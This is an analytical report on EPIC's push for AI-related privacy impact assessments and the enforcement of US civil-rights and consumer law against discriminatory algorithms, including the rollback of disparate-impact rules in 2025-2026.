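In GAO's survey of 24 agencies, only 6 said they "always" began assessments early enough to affect a system's design, and the other 18 said "sometimes". One agency said it frequently did them when the system was mostly or wholly complete, although Section 208 requires them before development begins. Twelve agencies said their privacy staff only sometimes knew of every system that needed an assessment, and one said they never did. The agencies were reporting on themselves, so actual practice may be worse. EPIC's *GAO Report Federal Agencies Lack Senior Leadership to Effectively Implement Privacy Programs*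 (2022) discloses that an EPIC lawyer was among the experts GAO consulted, but that does not affect the counts.

The same survey shows why EPIC thought assessments were worth saving. Twenty-two agencies found them useful for managing privacy risks, and 20 found them useful for influencing system design. Assessments seem to help when agencies complete them on time.

Agencies face few consequences for late privacy impact assessments. OMB oversees the assessments, but GAO found that half of the agencies could only sometimes hold their own staff accountable for completing them, and one never could. EPIC tried to enforce the requirement in court. In 2017 it sued a presidential commission that was asking states for voter records, and in 2018 it sued the Commerce Department and the Census Bureau over a planned census question about citizenship. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in both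 cases that EPIC lacked standing because it had not suffered the kind of harm that would entitle it to sue. The judges held that Congress wrote Section 208 to protect the privacy of the people whose data an agency collects, and that going without an assessment did not harm EPIC in that way.

EPIC says it eventually secured the deletion of the voter data, and the government dropped the citizenship question. Both probably happened less because EPIC sued than because President Trump had dissolved the commission and the Supreme Court had blocked the question in a separate case. EPIC now accepts that lawsuits by groups like itself are "not a reliable means" of enforcement.

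Section 208 therefore binds agencies, but nobody reliably enforces it. Adding nine reporting items and a testing programme would give agencies more requirements to meet late, unless OMB also attached a penalty. EPIC's 2023 memorandum proposed no penalty for missing assessments, but its 2024 comments proposed barring agencies from switching on a system until the assessment is complete. This is easier to defend in law than the risk threshold, because Congress said that the assessment must come first.

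### OMB's inquiry and EPIC's reply

EPIC's 2024 comments responded to a request for information that OMB published in the Federal Register (2024) on January 30. OMB issued the request because Biden, in his executive order on AI, had directed the agency to consider revising its guidance on Section 208. The order came less than three months after EPIC's memorandum and contained the same idea, though there is no direct evidence that EPIC inspired it.

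OMB asked 11 questions and gave the public until April 1 to respond. It asked which risks agencies should consider from the training and use of AI, including the inferences a system draws about people. It also asked how to avoid duplicating the separate AI impact assessments it was about to require, and what to do about personal data that agencies buy from commercial sources. Its 2003 guidance required an assessment when an agency systematically added purchased data to its own systems, but not when staff only occasionally looked someone up in a commercial database.

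EPIC repeated its three AI requirements and attached the 2023 memorandum. It also proposed that OMB run a single searchable database of impact assessments and that agencies name the vendors that supply surveillance tools and purchased data. It recommended that agencies publish the short preliminary reviews in which they decide whether a full assessment is necessary, so that outsiders could challenge a decision to skip it.

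EPIC went beyond assessments and asked that agencies be barred from buying data they would need a warrant to collect themselves. EPIC had good reason to want a firm rule, because agencies can describe almost any collection as minimal. In its 2023 assessment of the immigrant monitoring programme, ICE claimed to practise data minimisation fully, while keeping people's past locations and giving its employees and contractors full access to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), another advocacy group, also asked OMB to have agencies assess their data minimisation practices. According to EPIC (2024), a coalition of 27 organisations that it led supported its reforms.

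The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit that works on data policy, agreed that assessments should cover discrimination arising from the use of personal data. But it wanted them to complement a separate AI risk assessment without repeating it, since AI also creates risks to jobs, copyright and the climate that have little to do with personal data. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, under which an organisation that has already covered a point in its data protection assessment need not repeat it in its fundamental rights assessment. This is a better design than EPIC's, which would have put nearly everything into one privacy document, though EPIC's rested on a statute that was already in force.

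### The guidance and privacy law in 2026

OMB does not appear to have revised its guidance. In November 2024, its officials told GAO that they had reviewed the public comments but had no plans yet to issue new guidance. By January 2026, they had given GAO no update. The most recent guidance on privacy impact assessments was still Circular A-130, from 2016. In March 2026, GAO recommended that OMB help agencies build AI-specific considerations into the assessments, either by issuing new guidance or by sharing information. OMB did not comment on the recommendation and does not appear to have acted since.

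OMB's separate memoranda on AI achieved part of what EPIC wanted. The current memorandum requires impact assessments that cover a system's effects on privacy and civil rights and the suitability of its data, but only for systems that the agency classes as high-impact. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside that class, as reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Section 208 is not limited to high-impact systems, so a hiring tool that handles applicants' personal data would still need a privacy impact assessment. That assessment would provide little information about whether the tool picks the right people, because OMB never added the questions EPIC proposed.

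Section 208 does not restrict what private companies collect, so it cannot set the limits on companies' data that EPIC asked for in its submission. Congress would have to set them, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Separate federal statutes cover particular areas such as health records, and many states have their own privacy laws.

The main proposal in 2026 is the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that would replace 22 state privacy laws with one national standard. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, testified at a House hearing on the bill on June 3. Supporters said a single standard would make compliance easier for small businesses. Critics replied that it would weaken stronger state laws such as California's, according to the news agency IANS in *US Privacy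 Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). A weak national data minimisation rule could leave some people with less protection than they have now.

Congress has made more progress on children's data. In June, House negotiators announced a bipartisan agreement on a children's internet safety bill with provisions on privacy and data brokers, the companies that buy and sell personal information (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill*, 2026). On September 1, a House subcommittee set aside a proposed social media ban for children and advanced a bill on parental consent (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

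## Enforcing existing civil-rights and consumer law

Federal agencies could act on EPIC's third demand without new legislation, because they already enforce laws against discrimination and unfair business practices. These laws apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision. The new duties EPIC wanted would require a lender to test its software before using it. Existing law generally does not require this testing, but it makes the lender liable if the software discriminates.

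EPIC wrote little about enforcement in its submission. Besides asking OSTP for investigations and advice on bias, it named the Justice Department, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as agencies "capable of enforcing responsible AI obligations" against companies. It set out no enforcement priorities, penalties or budget for them. The passage seems to be about enforcing new obligations. EPIC argues from existing law more clearly where it discusses police grants, and in the petitions it filed elsewhere.

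### Three laws and a joint statement

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal financial assistance. It applies to a police force or hospital that takes a federal grant, but not to a company that takes no federal money. The agency that pays the grant enforces the law and can ultimately withdraw the funding.

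The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Neither test mentions race, so the FTC has to argue that a discriminatory system also causes an unfair injury.

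Fair lending law, mainly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, prohibits discrimination in credit and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse an applicant. This requirement is similar to the Blueprint's fourth principle, on notice and explanation, but it is legally binding.

On April 25, 2023, ten weeks before EPIC filed its submission, the heads of the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the FTC announced that existing civil-rights and consumer laws cover automated systems. In their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues noted that the CFPB had already told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from explaining why they refused credit. The FTC had warned that companies might break the law by using tools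 with discriminatory effects, or by releasing AI before assessing its risks. It had also made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

The statement ends with a note that it creates no new rights or obligations. The law firm WilmerHale (2023) judged that the statement contained nothing new and took it as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely soon. EPIC's submission mentions neither the statement nor the EEOC, which handles discrimination in hiring.

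### Federal grants for predictive policing

EPIC's main example was police funding. It wrote that by 2021 the Justice Department had awarded over $57 million to local police through its Smart Policing programmes, and had since awarded another $3,943,002 for "data-driven" policing and similar work. Both figures had appeared in EPIC's *Executive Order 14074 and Title VI Compliance* (2022), a letter to the Attorney General, so they were a year old. They also overstate spending on predictive policing, because Smart Policing grants pay for other things and EPIC gave no breakdown.

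EPIC put these sums next to the department's admission about its missing records, but the two concern different grants. According to a footnote in EPIC's later petition, *Title VI Compliance* (2023), the admission was about the Edward Byrne Memorial grants, which the department distributes by formula. Nobody outside the department can tell how much of that money was spent on prediction, and the department apparently cannot either. Gizmodo reported that the members of Congress who had asked about the grants waited nine months for a reply that left most of their questions unanswered.

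The Pasco County sheriff's office, which EPIC had also cited, did receive Smart Policing money. It ran three predictive programmes, all with Justice Department funding, according to PASCO Coalition's *Bureau of Justice Assistance’s Review of the Pasco County Sheriff’s Office* (2023), a letter from local campaigners. On July 24, 2021 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the office had written to residents to say it had enrolled them in one of these programmes. By August 6 the Justice Department had ordered work under the grant to stop while it checked whether the office was complying with the grant's terms. This was the fastest federal action in the affair, and it enforced a grant agreement rather than a civil-rights law.

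The department then commissioned an assessment of one of the three programmes, Focused Deterrence. The sheriff's staff gave residents points for their history with the police, including five for being on probation or leaving prison within the past three years and one for being the victim of a shooting. Officers reviewed the people with the highest scores and put some of them on lists for closer surveillance. Black residents made up 8.5% of the county's population but 16.4% of its list of violent "prolific offenders" and 10.7% of its narcotics list. The coalition described them as overrepresented by "as high as 200%", which is easy to misread because their share of the violent list was about twice their share of the population, not three times.

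These figures could have supported a Title VI claim under the rules in force in 2023, which covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. An investigator would have had to work through four points:

1. **Federal money.** The sheriff's office received a grant, so Title VI applied.
2. **A harmful disparity caused by a particular practice.** The sheriff could reply that the county's whole population is the wrong comparison, because the lists were drawn from people with a history of offending. The coalition's answer was that the points system counted arrests that might never have led to a conviction, so it partly measured where police had chosen to look.
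3. **Justification.** The office would have to show that the lists served a legitimate and important purpose, such as preventing violence. According to the coalition, the assessors did not discuss whether anyone had tested the scores for accuracy.
4. **A less discriminatory alternative.** Even a justified practice would be unlawful if another would work about as well with a smaller disparity. An investigator could recalculate the scores using only convictions and see who remained on the lists.

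Intentional discrimination is much harder to prove. The investigator would need evidence that the sheriff's office chose its criteria at least partly because of their effect on a racial group. The assessors did not report who chose the criteria or why. Software makes intent even harder to prove because a developer can build a discriminatory system without wanting to or noticing.

Residents could not have brought the disparate-impact claim themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. The coalition therefore asked the department to investigate, and there is no sign that the department did. It settled with the county's school district, but SPLC's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement* explains that the settlement concerned disability discrimination and did not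 directly address the sheriff's programme.

A private lawsuit ended another of the three programmes. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) describes how the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, sued over visits in which deputies looked for reasons to cite families, such as long grass or a missing house number. After more than three years, the sheriff admitted violating the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, paid a six-figure sum and promised never to revive the programme. The plaintiffs won because of how deputies had treated them. They did not rely on Title VI or need to prove anything about the algorithm's accuracy or its effect on racial groups.

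### EPIC's petitions and complaints

On September 27, 2023, less than three months after the submission, EPIC asked the Attorney General to investigate grants for ShotSpotter. This system uses microphones on buildings and lamp posts to detect possible gunfire, and staff at its manufacturer, SoundThinking, review the sounds before alerting the police. EPIC wanted the Justice Department to pause funding during the investigation, publish a list of the purchases it had funded, and issue guidance on how Title VI applies to automated surveillance.

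The petition made a more complete legal case than the submission had. EPIC pointed out that the department's regulations require a prompt investigation whenever information indicates "a possible failure to comply", so an investigation did not require proof of discrimination. EPIC's best evidence came from Chicago, where the sensors covered 80% of Black residents, 65% of Latino residents and 30% of white residents. The city's inspector general had examined 50,176 alerts over 17 months and found that only 9.1% led police to evidence of a gun crime.

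EPIC went too far in treating the remaining alerts as false, because somebody may fire a gun and leave before the police arrive. The 9.1% figure is therefore closer to a minimum for the system's accuracy than an estimate of it. Wired's *US Justice Department Urged to Investigate Gunshot Detector Purchases* (2023) noted that SoundThinking disputed the allegations. The company had commissioned its own studies of accuracy, and it said that it placed sensors where gun violence was worst. That would be a serious justification under Title VI, since residents of those areas may want a faster response to shootings. EPIC replied that crime records partly reflect past policing. This is less true of records of homicides, which the company also used, than of records of minor offences.

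Neither EPIC nor the inspector general could settle the matter because SoundThinking kept the exact locations of its sensors secret, so investigators had to estimate them from the number of police dispatches in each district. The Justice Department could have demanded the locations from the police forces it funded, which is a good reason to leave such cases to an agency with investigative powers.

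The department does not appear to have announced an investigation or paused the grants. In May 2024, lawmakers asked the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general to examine that department's funding of ShotSpotter, including possible violations of Title VI (U.S. Senate, 2024). EPIC's *Senators Call on DHS to Investigate Federal Funding of ShotSpotter* notes that the lawmakers' letter cited EPIC's petition. Chicago switched the system off that September because of a decision by its mayor.

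In 2019 EPIC complained to the FTC that HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, had engaged in unfair and deceptive practices. HireVue later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but the FTC announced no case. In January 2024 EPIC complained about Fraud Detect, a Thomson Reuters product that scores people who claim public benefits, and no public action seems to have followed that complaint either. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of public action does not prove that it ignored the complaints.

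### What existing law achieved

In December 2023, the FTC brought a major case on AI and discrimination against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It alleged that the company had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, and that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff allegedly followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families. The FTC also said false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. It called Rite Aid's conduct unfair because the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, such as testing the system's accuracy. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms built from them.

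In November 2024 a federal court approved a $2.275 million settlement of a private suit against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants. Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers said the score relied on credit history and did not account for the vouchers that would pay much of their rent. The Justice Department had supported them by filing a statement that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening software. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation validated the score.

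Neither case needed a new statute. The ban on unfair practices dates from 1938 and the Fair Housing Act from 1968, and both still apply when companies use AI. Both cases led to the kind of restriction EPIC wanted, a ban on a system that had not met a reasonable standard.

But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, and the customers it had wrongly accused received no compensation from the settlement. The FTC also alleged that the company had no procedure for tracking false matches, records of which would have been the best evidence of harm. Without a duty to test and keep records, a company can leave investigators less to find by not looking for problems. EPIC's proposed duties would therefore have made existing law easier to enforce, which is a better argument for them than its claim that voluntary frameworks had failed.

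### The withdrawal from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law that included such liability. On December 10 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, where it had been since 1966. It issued the rule without inviting public comment, and the rule took effect the same day. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* that the department will no longer investigate such claims.

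The department's main legal reason was that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so regulations that go further are probably invalid. The Supreme Court gave this some support in *Sandoval*, noting "considerable tension" between the regulations and its earlier decisions, but it assumed the regulations were valid without deciding the question. The department also relied on a 2024 ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

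Its other main argument was that organisations facing liability for unequal results will treat people differently by race to even out the numbers, which may be unconstitutional. This worry is reasonable for hiring managers with quotas in mind but weaker for software, because a developer can often reduce a disparity by removing a poor criterion for everyone. Pasco County, for example, could have stopped giving points to shooting victims without considering anybody's race.

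The department conceded that statistics on unequal results can still help prove intent. Grant recipients must still have racial data available for the department. Pillsbury, a law firm, sees a tension between the new rule and the Attorney General's July 2025 advice that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

The practical loss is smaller than the legal one, because the department had seldom used the power. It described its enforcement of the disparate-impact rules since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". The department had a reason to play down rules it wanted to abolish, but the figures support its description. It made about 21,600 awards over four years, but conducted just over 100 Title VI investigations and compliance reviews from fiscal 2020 to 2024, including those about intentional discrimination. Most of that period fell under President Biden, whose officials had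 promised vigorous enforcement.

Other departments followed in 2026:

- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil-rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department did the same in July. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reports that the standard had mostly affected school discipline.
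- The health department, whose predecessor wrote the first Title VI regulations in 1964, has also issued a final rule, as described in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

Employment law is more resistant, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would presume that selection procedures are related to the job and let employers defend them as merely rational or helpful. Most hiring software would probably pass that test. The opinion does not bind the courts, though, and job applicants can still sue.

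In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its main regulation against lending discrimination. The bureau cannot abolish lenders' duty to explain why they refused credit, because that duty is in the statute.

The FTC has been more selective. In July 2025 the White House told it to review past investigations and orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It said the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and the order burdened innovation. But the FTC has continued to pursue false claims about AI. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said tests had found it 53% accurate on general content. In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies to explain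 how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots, using the kind of investigatory power EPIC had wanted agencies to use.

A federal agency still protects customers who buy a product because of a false claim. But when software used by a landlord or benefits office wrongly rejects someone, that person has less federal help than in 2023 and depends more on private lawsuits and state law.
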